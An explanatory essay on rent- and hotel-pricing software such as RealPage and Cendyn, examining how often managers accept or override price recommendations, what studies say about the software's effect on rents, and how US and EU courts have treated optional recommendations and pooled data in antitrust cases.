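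RealPage presents its advisers as a service to owners, saying on its website that they review prices daily, recommend adjustments and check that the software's settings match the owner's investment strategy. An owner might well want this. The company that manages a building often doesn't own it, and a property manager may cut a rent too far because an empty flat makes her look bad. A written reason shows the owner why she departed from the advice, and a second opinion may catch a mistake. The government reports that one customer valued the system because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion.

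The government cites the same remark as evidence that RealPage gained influence over pricing and property managers lost it. Both interpretations can be right, because a check that prevents panicky price cuts will also prevent some sound ones.

In a separate lawsuit brought by renters, RealPage and 49 landlords argued in the *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2023) that, at most, each landlord had independently chosen the software in its own interest and then used it "to varying degrees". The features described in the government's complaint allow such variation, since a landlord could widen the auto-accept limits, turn auto-accept off or have its own staff review refusals.

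RealPage's customer is the landlord, but the person who reviews the software's recommendations each morning is usually the landlord's employee. A landlord can have complete discretion over its rents while giving its property managers very little. Even if RealPage never punished anyone for declining a recommendation, a property manager could have had good reason to worry about what her regional manager would think.

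## Statistical studies of price recommendations and rents

The Department of Justice reports that, for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, an average of 40 to 50 percent of landlords' final floor-plan rents nationwide were within 1 percent of RealPage's recommendation. Nearly 60 percent were within 2.5 percent, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent.

RealPage counts a rent within 1 percent of its recommendation as an acceptance, so the first figure fits its 2024 statement that customers accepted fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases. That figure is hard to reconcile with Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), in which renters cite a RealPage employee as saying that landlords adopted 80 to 90 percent of prices "without any deviation". The employee may have been using a looser definition of acceptance, or referring to renewals or particular customers.

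### What closeness shows

A property manager can refuse a recommendation and still charge a rent close to it. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,030. If she keeps the rent at $2,000, it is 1.5 percent below the recommendation and is included in the "nearly 60 percent". If the software instead recommends $2,015 and she keeps the rent at $2,000, her refusal counts as an acceptance under RealPage's own definition.

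These cases could be common. If one morning's recommended changes were spread evenly between a 3 percent cut and a 3 percent rise, and the manager refused them all, a third of her unchanged rents would be within 1 percent of the recommendation, 83 percent within 2.5 percent, and all of them within 5 percent. The Department of Justice doesn't report how large RealPage's recommended changes usually were, so its figures can't show how many of the close matches came from following advice.

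The government argues that the acceptance rate understates RealPage's influence, which is also possible. Suppose the software recommends a 3 percent rise every week and the manager allows 1.5 percent. Under RealPage's definition, each of these decisions is a refusal, yet the rent is almost 13 percent higher after eight weeks. One RealPage employee thought the gap between the recommended and final rents measured influence better than the acceptance rate. But the gap can mislead too, as three invented cases with the same recommendation of $2,030 show.

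| Rent she would have set without advice | Rent she sets | Gap from the recommendation | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,030 | $2,030 | None | None |
| $2,000 | $2,030 | None | $30 |
| $1,950 | $2,000 | 1.5% | $50 |

The advice has its largest effect in the last case, which RealPage would count as a refusal. To measure influence, a researcher needs to know what the manager would have charged for the same flat on the same day without the recommendation, and acceptance records don't contain that figure.

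Acceptance can also change without any change in the software. At an online meeting in May 2021, a RealPage employee told landlords that acceptance had grown 11 percent in six months and was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level. Landlords at the meeting described raising rents again as the market recovered. Managers who had refused increases in a weak market may have agreed with them as conditions improved.

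### Markdown advice at Zara

It is easier to tell what managers at the fashion retailer Zara would have done without advice, because their pricing habits before the software are well known. Managers cut prices when they expected stock to be left over at the end of a clearance sale. They also merged price categories, which left them fewer prices to set. The software instead recommended the prices it predicted would bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes remained unsold.

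*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied 374,366 pricing decisions from seven Zara clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. One manager set prices in each country. Managers in countries where Zara owned the shops had to use the price-recommendation software but could override it, while franchise managers could ignore it. In the first sale, Zara's own managers set exactly the recommended price in 61.0 percent of cases and franchise managers in 46.4 percent.

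Even these exact matches are hard to interpret. At least half of the recommendations in that sale were to leave the price alone, so a manager who never changed anything would have matched at least half of them. The overrides are more informative, and they fit the old habit. Franchise managers went below the recommended price in 38.5 percent of cases and above it in 15.1 percent. Managers were also more likely to override when stock was selling slowly, and those who did tended to merge more categories than the software advised.

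A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two groups. Each additional price category raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points for Zara's own managers but lowered it by 1.5 points for franchise managers. Busy people should follow the software more if that is the easiest option, but falling back on an old rule may take an experienced manager even less thought.

Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it began showing managers their revenue relative to the original value of their stock, which had no detectable effect on franchise managers. In 2012 it added each manager's figure from the same week a year earlier, and franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of Zara's own managers. Zara had not made recommendations harder to refuse, so a useful comparison on the screen can apparently raise acceptance without added friction.

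Zara made each change everywhere at once, so the study had to use Zara's own managers as the comparison group. The estimate is right only if adherence in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Franchise managers who had followed the software least before the second change increased their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by almost 5 points. Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean.

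The advice seems to have been good. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge they can't tell whether a manager who set the recommended price was persuaded by it or already had it in mind.

### Hotel managers who rarely log in

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine European hotels that bought pricing advice from the same company. The data cover about 14 months and record the daily recommendation, the actual price and the bookings for every room type and arrival date. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click. To choose a different price, they had to open another screen and type it in.

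The researchers focused on about 2 million daily observations in which the price had started out equal to the recommendation. The recommendation then changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they set it to exactly the recommended price 84 percent of the time. As a share of new recommendations rather than price changes, the acceptance rate was only about one in six.

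Managers were also more likely to copy a recommendation when it was far from the current price. When the recommendation had moved by more than 10 percent, 95 percent of the price changes they made were exact copies. This matters for auto-accept settings that send only large changes to a person for review, because if property managers behaved the same way, they might leave a large recommendation waiting for weeks and then accept it unchanged.

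Garcia and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model in which attention and thought are costly. They write the best price, as a percentage change from the current one, as

*p*\* = *x* + *y* + *z*

The algorithm has data on *x*, such as demand inferred from recent bookings. The manager learns *y* if she pays attention, perhaps remembering that the chef is on leave, and learns *z* only if she thinks harder. Keeping the old price takes no effort, copying the recommendation takes some attention, and setting her own price takes both attention and thought. Her loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, so a price that is 10 percent off loses her 100 times as much as one that is 1 percent off. She therefore ignores small errors. A large change in the recommendation can make even a very busy manager act, but she is then likely to copy the recommendation because she has no time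 to think.

In the model, the software company also has a reason to exaggerate its recommendations. Changing a price takes the algorithm no effort, so the company wants prices changed more often than the manager changes them, and a larger recommended change is more likely to get the manager's attention. Managers who set their own price changed it by only about 0.72 percent for each 1 percent change in the recommendation, as if they expected some exaggeration. The researchers estimate that the algorithm inflated its changes by a factor of 1.2, recommending a 12 percent rise when its own information implied 10 percent. They inferred this from the managers' behaviour and did not see the algorithm, so ordinary caution among managers could account for some of the estimated exaggeration.

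According to the model, the managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent compared with never changing a price. Applying every recommendation automatically would have reduced them by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel. About four-fifths of the gain would have come from changing prices more often. This is a good argument for auto-accept from the hotel's point of view, although the results come from a simulation and no hotel in the study tried auto-accept.

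The researchers also chose hotels that were not next to another client of the same company, to reduce concerns about collusion. Their results therefore show how effort affects a manager's use of advice when her nearest competitor does not use the same software. For landlords using RealPage, the nearest competitor often did use it.

### Rents and occupancy

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared buildings with and without pricing software in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They had annual asking rents and occupancy for each building, and used archived websites, press releases and social media to identify which management companies used the software. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used it.

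They wanted to separate two possible effects of the software. It might help each landlord respond faster to changes in demand (responsive pricing), and it might also recommend the rents that would maximize the combined profits of all its users (coordination). They use "coordination" to mean only that rents look coordinated, and make no claim about how that came about or whether it was legal.

| Comparison | If pricing is only responsive | If pricing is only coordinated | What they found |
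|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and fuller buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users with more users of the same software nearby | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

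The recession result is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, a defence by the landlords' association AAMD, says that the programs recommend lower rents when flats stay empty, and the recession result supports this. The result for neighbourhoods with many users also suggests coordination, unless costs rose there as well.

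Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities chose between buildings. They then calculated what each landlord's costs would have to be to explain the observed rents, first assuming that landlords maximized their own profits and then that users of the same software maximized their joint profits. If an assumption is right, the unexplained part of the costs should be unrelated to market features that affect only how much landlords can charge above cost, such as the number of similar buildings nearby. The test compares how closely the two assumptions meet that condition.

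For 2009 to 2017, a model in which users of the same product maximized their joint profits fitted the data significantly better than a model of competition. This was true of both YieldStar, RealPage's product at the time, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which another company then owned. The researchers found no significant sign of coordination between users of the two products. After RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, the test could no longer clearly distinguish full coordination from competition, perhaps because RealPage had not yet combined the products.

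The LRO result complicates the Department of Justice's explanation because LRO, unlike YieldStar, relies mainly on information that landlords enter themselves. If LRO already worked that way before 2017, sharing confidential data through the software can't be the only reason that users' rents looked coordinated. Landlords may have shared information directly with each other, both programs may have made similar errors, or the result may reflect something else that users of the same software have in common. The test can also favor the better of two explanations when both are wrong.

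Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each flat priced with the software in 2019. With 4.2 million such flats nationwide, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The estimate leaves out any increase by landlords who didn't use the software but could charge more because their competitors did.

### The White House estimate

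In December 2024, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published a larger estimate. UC Berkeley School of Information's *How Algorithmic Collusion in Rent Pricing Works* puts it at about 4 percent of rent, more than $800 a year for an affected flat, and $3.8 billion nationally in 2023. The smaller estimate of $25 a month comes to $300 a year.

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers explains that it tried to isolate the cost of coordination and did not estimate the software's overall effect on rents. The estimate therefore excludes any savings from more responsive pricing. The Council also calculated this cost by assuming that users coordinated, so its figure is not additional evidence that they did.

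The calculation depends on elasticity, the percentage change in demand when rent rises by 1 percent. A building that raises its rent alone loses many renters to its neighbours, but if every building raises its rent, renters have fewer places to go. In its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), the Council of Economic Advisers took elasticities of −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all buildings together from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. It then chose a value between them based on the share of flats using RealPage's software.

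The 2026 version of the paper revises these elasticities to −3.26 and −1.30. A textbook rule shows how much the change could matter. If *c* is the cost of renting out one more flat and *e* is the size of the elasticity, the most profitable rent is

*p* = *c* / (1 − 1/*e*)

Suppose competing landlords charge $2,000, and a quarter of flats use the software. Moving a quarter of the way towards full coordination raises the rent by $97 with the 2024 elasticities and by $170 with the 2026 elasticities. The Council's calculation may respond somewhat differently, but its result depends on inputs that have since changed a good deal.

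Different assumptions about who coordinates may explain some of the gap between the two published estimates. The Council's measure of usage covers both YieldStar and LRO, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim assume for their $25 figure that each product's users coordinate only among themselves. They estimate that the increase would be $53 a month, or about $640 a year, if users of both products coordinated as one group.

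### Objections and newer work

RealPage stresses that landlords are free to refuse its recommendations, and says its software gives much more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. Coordination is still possible under that weighting, because software focused on one building's leasing can recommend a high rent if its estimate of how renters will respond is based on the assumption that nearby buildings will raise their rents too. Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to RealPage's algorithm, so they can't say whether its estimate used that assumption.

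A PYMNTS article, based on work by the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, argues that the gains from coordination are small because apartment buildings are nearly full. If one building raises its rent, its neighbours have few empty apartments for renters who want to leave, so they put little competitive pressure on it even without coordination.

The article also points out that a landlord acting alone may have good reason to leave a flat empty for a while in the hope of a higher rent. An extra $50 a month over a one-year lease would cover about nine days of vacancy in a flat that rents for $2,000 a month. Higher rents and more vacancies therefore do not by themselves prove coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim's test leaves out this kind of waiting. They consider it less important for long leases than for hotel rooms or airline seats, which become worthless after a fixed date.

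Better information could also raise rents without any coordination. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a method to distinguish this effect from coordination. They look for costs that would make the observed rents profitable for landlords who each act alone, whatever those landlords might have known about the market. If no such costs exist, better information can't explain the rents. Their January 2026 abstract describes the method but gives no results.

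### Higher rents without full acceptance

A software company may not want to recommend coordinated rents. According to Calder-Wang and Kim's summary, the economist Joseph Harrington argues in his 2022 work on outsourced pricing algorithms that the software seller has an incentive to recommend competitive prices, because higher prices could put off new customers. A landlord who charges too much loses renters to competitors, including those who never bought the software. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that the benefits of coordination grow as more landlords join, so coordinated recommendations could help a company keep its existing customers.

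Shared software can also raise rents across buildings without anyone intending to coordinate. If it underestimates how many renters a higher rent would drive away, it will make the same mistake in every building that uses it. Under the textbook pricing rule, a program that estimates the elasticity of demand at −3 when the true value is −3.26 recommends a rent of $2,080 instead of $2,000. If only one landlord followed that advice, they might soon notice the empty flats. If neighbouring buildings make the same mistake, renters have fewer cheaper places to go, and the error is harder to see.

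Rents can rise in either case even if managers often refuse. Suppose a share *s* of buildings use the software, which recommends rents *d* dollars above the competitive level. Their managers go a fraction *w* of the way from the rent they would otherwise choose to the recommendation. When rents across the market rise by an average of $1, landlords choosing for themselves raise theirs by *β* dollars. The average increase across all buildings is then

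*m* = *swd* / (1 − *β*(1 − *sw*))

If half of buildings use the software, its recommendations are $100 too high, managers move 40 percent of the way toward them, and *β* = 0.5, the average rent rises by $33. Users charge $50 more, and landlords who have never seen a recommendation charge about $17 more. A manager with the software might sincerely say that she rejected a $100 increase and relied on her own judgment, but the software had already raised the rents she used to judge the market.

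Under this model, making refusal harder would raise *w*, and rents would rise across the market. Friction could also help sustain coordination. When competitors charge high rents, each landlord has a reason to undercut them to fill its own flats, and coordination breaks down if enough landlords do. A required justification, a call from an adviser or an auto-accept setting could make undercutting less common. This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

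### Separating friction from the rest of the software

None of the rent studies can isolate the effect of auto-accept or override friction. Calder-Wang and Kim know which management companies bought the software, but not which recommendations each manager accepted or which settings each used. A company that adopts RealPage's software gets the forecasts, shared data, approval screen and advisers together, so comparing users with non-users measures their combined effect. Annual rent data are also too infrequent to show what happened after a particular recommendation.

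The Zara and hotel studies have the detailed records that the rent studies lack, but neither varied override friction. Zara changed the information on the screen. The hotels kept the same screens throughout, and the researchers inferred the effort of using them from how rarely managers changed a price.

RealPage's records could provide a better test if some landlords turned on auto-accept well after adopting the software. Researchers could compare rents in those landlords' buildings before and after the change with rents in similar buildings whose landlords kept reviewing every recommendation. Both groups would have the same algorithm and shared data. However, landlords may have turned on auto-accept because they expected rents to rise, so the most useful cases would be those in which a head office turned it on for all its buildings on the same day, in both strong and weak markets.

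## Court rulings on whether optional price recommendations can be an unlawful agreement

Landlords who use pricing software may not have broken the law, even if the software raises rents across a market. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only to agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Landlords who separately decide to charge more haven't made an agreement, even if they watch what the others do.

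An agreement can be horizontal, between competitors, or vertical, such as between a manufacturer and a shop. Plaintiffs in software cases usually allege a combination of the two, called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub, its contracts with customers are the spokes, and the rim is an agreement among the customers, without which there are only separate contracts.

Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements, including price-fixing among competitors, as unlawful without examining their effects. Under the rule of reason, courts examine the market and weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

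Acceptance and override records can be evidence of both an agreement and its effects. If competing hotels all keep accepting the same software's recommendations when any one of them could gain by undercutting the rest, they may have an understanding not to undercut each other. Frequent overrides make both an understanding and a large effect on prices less likely, although a recommendation can still influence the prices that managers set themselves.

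### Silence as consent in Eturas

In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about a default discount cap in booking software. Lithuanian travel agencies sold package holidays on their websites through E-TURAS, a booking system they licensed from the company Eturas. According to the judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces, the company's director emailed at least one agency in August 2009, asking it to vote on cutting the online discount from 4 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Two days later, at 12:20 p.m., the system's administrator told at least two agencies through an internal mailbox that, starting at 2 p.m., the system would reduce any discount above 3 percent to 3 percent.

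Agencies could still offer discounts above 3 percent, but they had to take extra technical steps. A customer who would have received 5 percent off a 1,000-litas holiday now paid 970 litas instead of 950 unless the agency took those steps. The message gave 100 minutes' notice, but only to agencies that opened it.

Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in an unlawful practice and treated the agencies' failure to object as consent. Some agencies replied that they had never read the message, or had made so few sales through E-TURAS that they paid no attention to changes to it. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU court whether it could presume that the agencies knew about the cap and had agreed to it by staying silent.

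EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as explicit agreements. A concerted practice requires coordination between companies, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. The court first held that, because of the presumption of innocence, a judge can't conclude that an agency knew about the cap merely because the administrator sent a message. Other evidence may justify presuming that it knew, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show otherwise, for example by proving that it didn't look at the message.

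An agency that knew about the cap and did nothing could be presumed to have taken part in the practice. It could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the practice to the authorities, sending the administrator a clear objection, or systematically giving discounts above the cap.

The automatic cap was therefore not enough to establish consent. An agency that never noticed the cap had not agreed to it, even if it charged the same prices as an agency that welcomed it. An agency that knew about the cap and disliked it, but gave up on overriding it because of the extra steps, is in a worse position under the ruling because its records would look like those of a willing participant. But one clear objection to the administrator could be enough to show that it did not consent, which is easier than overriding the cap on every booking.

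The Lithuanian court then had to decide what each agency had known. It applied the ruling later in 2016, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017).

Under US law, knowledge and silence are not enough to establish an unlawful agreement. Companies can knowingly follow each other's prices without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, so plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must also allege "plus factors", circumstances that make independent decisions a less likely explanation. The main US rulings on pricing software all concern motions to dismiss, which test only the allegations, so none of them found that landlords or hotels had fixed prices.

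### The renters' cases against RealPage and Yardi

The Middle District of Tennessee's *In re RealPage* opinion of December 28, 2023 dealt with lawsuits by apartment renters and by student housing tenants. Mondaq (2024) reports that Judge Waverly Crenshaw dismissed the students' claims because they had not plausibly shown that the defendants had power over regional markets. The students relied on what they called admissions by the defendants, but all except one concerned revenue rather than price.

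The apartment renters' case survived, although the landlords argued that they had each chosen the software independently. Pooled data was central to the allegations. Crenshaw described software that "spits out price recommendations based on that private competitor data" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2024).

Crenshaw did not accept that the alleged scheme was unlawful per se. Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) attributes this to the novelty of an alleged agreement that worked through pricing software. Under the rule of reason, the renters have to show harm to competition, so they need evidence that landlords used the software and evidence of how much it changed rents. When the US government sued RealPage in 2024, it also relied on the rule of reason and focused on landlords' agreement to share information. Clifford Chance (2024)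 suggests that it may have been reacting to Crenshaw's ruling.

In *Duffy v Yardi Systems Inc* (2024), Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss a similar case against Yardi, another maker of rent-pricing software, and landlords who used its software. The renters alleged that each landlord had a contract with Yardi, and that the landlords had also agreed with each other to supply confidential data and use the software.

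Lasnik inferred the second agreement partly from Yardi's marketing, which advertised its software as a way to raise rents. According to Holland & Knight, he reasoned that the software could work as advertised only if every landlord handed over confidential data. According to MLex's *Yardi, multifamily property managers fail to get US antitrust claims dismissed* (2024), he wrote that using an intermediary "does not preclude the existence of an agreement or change its unlawful nature". He also "respectfully" disagreed with the Tennessee court and held that the per se rule applied.

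His inference is reasonable while renters haven't yet seen the software's code, but advertising is weak evidence of how a product works. A landlord might hand over its data only because the software needs it to forecast demand for that landlord's own buildings. The code and data records could show whether one landlord's information changed another's recommended rents.

### Las Vegas hotels and the 90 percent figure

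Two groups of hotel guests sued over pricing software from Cendyn, and appeal courts reached opposite results. Cendyn's GuestRev recommends room prices at least once a day. Hotels can put it on "autopilot", which uploads the prices automatically, and only staff with "override permissions" can change them. Both groups cited Cendyn's claim that its customers accept 90 percent of recommendations.

In the first case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip alleged that the hotels had agreed to use Cendyn's software and follow its price recommendations. A federal district court dismissed the case in May 2024 because the guests had not alleged enough facts to suggest such an agreement. On appeal, the guests dropped that claim and argued only that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained competition.

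Judge Carlos Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The licence required Cendyn to provide the software and the hotel to pay for it, but the hotel could set its own room prices. Bea compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a later checkout, but each would still want to win customers from the others.

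The 90 percent figure did not change the result. Bea wrote that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or finds them easy to use. The guests had not said which employees could override prices or how they got permission, so the court knew little about how hard it was to reject a recommendation.

Bea also limited the ruling in two ways. The analysis might be different if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information, which the guests did not allege, and the option to refuse a recommendation would not protect hotels that had agreed with each other to follow it. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

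### Atlantic City hotels and the revived complaint

In the second case, guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City alleged that the software used each hotel's confidential prices and occupancy to recommend prices to its competitors, and that the hotels knew this. They also gave more details about override friction, alleging that Cendyn reserved overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them.

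A district judge dismissed the guests' case in September 2024. The judge found no adequate allegation that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data, and noted that the hotels had adopted the software over a 14-year period and still had the final say on prices. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) and sent the case back. The appeal court thought the guests had alleged pooling clearly enough and couldn't be expected to explain how private software worked before they had access to evidence about it. It gave less weight to the adoption dates than to the hotels' continuous use of the software from 2018.

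The court found two kinds of parallel behaviour in the complaint. The hotels all used the software to set prices, and most charged more as they filled fewer rooms. From 2017 to 2019, their combined occupancy allegedly fell 8 percent while room revenue rose about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them.

These figures are consistent with the guests' explanation, but they are weak evidence by themselves. US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, so general inflation could account for more than half of the later increase. One defendant, the Hard Rock, opened in 2018 and may have drawn guests from the others and added to the group's total revenue. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

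The court gave more weight to the hotels' apparent failure to compete for gamblers. Suppose a hotel rents 800 rooms a night at $150, and a $10 price cut would fill 50 more. Its room revenue would fall by $1,000, so an ordinary hotel would keep the higher price. A casino hotel that earns $100 from gambling for each extra room would gain $5,000 from gambling and come out $4,000 ahead, before cleaning costs. If it doesn't cut its price, it may be relying on an understanding with its competitors.

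A hotel may also expect its competitors to match a price cut. If they did, and the hotel filled only 5 extra rooms, it would lose $7,300 in room revenue and gain $500 from gambling. Keeping the price high would then make sense without any agreement. The Third Circuit acknowledged that hotels in a market with few competitors can lawfully behave this way, but thought the alleged facts went further. It wrote that "we can think of no other explanation" for them.

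According to the court's figures, casinos provided about 72 percent of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City in 2017, and rooms about 11 percent. By 2019 the shares were about 55 and 19 percent. If the two annual reports counted revenue in the same way, rooms had become a more important source of income, and hotels may have had more reason to charge more for them. But gambling still brought in far more than rooms, so the guests' argument keeps some force.

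### The freedom to refuse

Defendants argue that software can't fix prices if its users are free to ignore it. The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed briefs supporting the hotels, compares Cendyn's product to a human revenue manager who studies competitors' public prices and makes suggestions that the hotel can "take or leave". It also asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel with the same pricing formulas.

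The Excel comparison is fair if each company works separately with its own information. It doesn't fit the Atlantic City allegations, in which hotels send confidential data to a shared system and receive prices based partly on their competitors' data. The Third Circuit drew this distinction and quoted a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect confidential pricing strategies from every company in a market and tell them all what to charge.

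Both appeal courts also agree that the option to refuse is not a complete defence. If competitors agree to follow recommendations, the agreement is unlawful even if some of them later break it. The option to refuse can still make it harder to prove that they agreed.

Sellers who often reject recommended prices have a stronger defence than sellers who are merely free to do so. The Third Circuit said that plaintiffs may well fail if the alleged conspirators "routinely varied" from recommended prices. On that reasoning, RealPage's acceptance rate of less than half for new-lease recommendations should help landlords more than Cendyn's 90 percent rate helps hotels. But a court would need to check how RealPage counts acceptances and whether managers charged more or less than it recommended. A hotel that charges $170 when the software recommends $150 is rejecting the recommendation without competing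 on price. More useful evidence would be how often the hotel charged less than the recommendation while it had empty rooms. In *Eturas*, an agency could clear itself by offering discounts above the cap, which made its holidays cheaper.

### An agreed starting point

The US government answers the defence by arguing that competitors can unlawfully agree on a starting point for prices, even if they end up charging different prices. It made this argument in statements of interest, which it can file in other parties' lawsuits to explain how it interprets the law. The Department of Justice (2024) sent the Yardi court a copy of its earlier statement in the RealPage case, and did the same in the Atlantic City case. It also supported the guests in *Gibson* in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2024).

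*Plymouth Dealers' Association v. United States* (1960) supports the argument that optional price recommendations can be an unlawful agreement. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that had circulated a price list to its members. The dealers could charge other prices, but they had agreed to use the list as a starting point.

An agreement on list prices can raise what buyers pay even if nobody pays the list price. Suppose each dealer would normally ask $20,000 for a car and accept $19,000 after bargaining. If the dealers all agree to ask $21,000 and buyers still bargain them down by $1,000, each buyer pays $20,000 instead. The dealers' acceptance rate would be zero if courts counted only sales at the list price. Buyers might bargain harder and cancel the increase, but under the per se rule the government wouldn't have to prove that buyers paid more.

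The starting-point argument rebuts the claim that optional prices are always lawful, but it still requires an agreement among the competitors. Bea distinguished *Gibson* from the car dealers' case on this ground. The dealers had agreed to use the list, while the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed to use the software. Two hotels that independently buy the same advice may start from similar prices every morning without any agreement between them.

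Plaintiffs have tried to prove an agreement among competitors with evidence about shared data. A court may infer a common plan if a hotel gives a software company its confidential prices knowing that competitors do the same and that the company uses everyone's data to advise them all. The inference is stronger if the hotels also expect each other to follow the advice. Without that expectation, each could share its data to get better forecasts and then undercut the others.

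### Pooled data and override friction

Pooled confidential data has carried more weight than defaults or override friction in the US cases.

| Case | Result | Confidential data from competitors | Acceptance and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eturas*, EU Court of Justice, 2016 | Agencies that knew of the cap can be presumed to have taken part | Not the issue | Silence could count as consent, and regular larger discounts could rebut it |
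| RealPage renters, 2023 | Apartment renters' case continued under the rule of reason | Allegedly pooled | Landlords' argument about independent use did not end the case |
| *Duffy v. Yardi*, 2024 | Case continued under the per se rule | Allegedly pooled | Landlords allegedly agreed to use the software |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn*, Ninth Circuit, 2025 | Dismissal upheld | No pooling alleged | 90 percent acceptance could reflect trust or convenience |
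| *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Case revived | Allegedly pooled | 90 percent acceptance and limits on overrides supported the claim |

Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus among US courts that complaints alleging an agreement between competitors can survive only if they also allege that a software company pooled the competitors' confidential data to make recommendations. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* emphasizes that courts are more likely to infer an agreement if each competitor knew that its data helped to set the others' recommended prices.

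The two Cendyn cases come closest to testing how much friction matters, because both involved the same software company, the same override permissions and the same 90 percent figure. The guests who alleged pooling and an agreement among hotels won their appeal, while those who relied on separate licences lost. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) see a potential conflict between the two appeal courts that could lead to Supreme Court review. But the courts were answering different questions, so the conflict may be smaller than it appears.

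The comparison is also imperfect because the Atlantic City guests alleged stricter limits on overrides. The Third Circuit said 90 percent acceptance supported an inference of agreement, "especially" given the practical difficulty of charging a different price. Among these US rulings, this is the clearest example of a court giving weight to override friction.

However, friction can also make acceptance weaker evidence of an agreement, because busy staff without override permissions might follow the software whether or not their employers had agreed to anything. Suppose that 90 of 100 groups of colluding hotels would accept most recommendations, compared with 30 of 100 groups of independent hotels. High acceptance would then triple the odds that a group was colluding. If overriding were so difficult that 60 of the independent groups would also accept most recommendations, high acceptance would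 raise the odds by only half.

Override friction is better evidence of an agreement if the hotels wanted it as a safeguard against undercutting. A system that restricts overrides and scores hotels on them could reassure each hotel that the others will keep to the agreement, particularly if they can see each other's scores. Evidence in the Atlantic City case may show who received the scores and whether any hotel asked for tighter limits. If Cendyn used the scores only to find errors in its forecasts, they would be weak evidence of collusion.

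None of these US rulings decides whether override friction could make software unlawful without an agreement among competitors. Bea left open whether a company restrains trade if it independently hands binding control of its prices to someone else, because the Las Vegas guests had not alleged that the hotels did so. A future plaintiff might argue that a hotel has given up control if its staff can't realistically override the software. The plaintiff would need to show who could refuse a recommendation, what refusing required, and what happened to people who refused.

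## Settlement terms and laws on acceptance settings and overrides

In November 2025, the US government and RealPage proposed a settlement with detailed rules on auto-accept, price floors and overrides. No court had found any of these features unlawful, and RealPage admits no wrongdoing in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The settlement is a consent judgment, which a court enters as an enforceable order.

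Part IV of the judgment bars RealPage, with limited exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data to generate recommendations. RealPage can train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Part V covers the features that affect how customers accept and refuse recommendations.

### Limits on auto-accept and on recommendations

Under Part V, RealPage can offer auto-accept only if the customer individually sets its limits, including the largest rise or cut that can take effect without review. This rules out default limits like the 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week that the government alleged.

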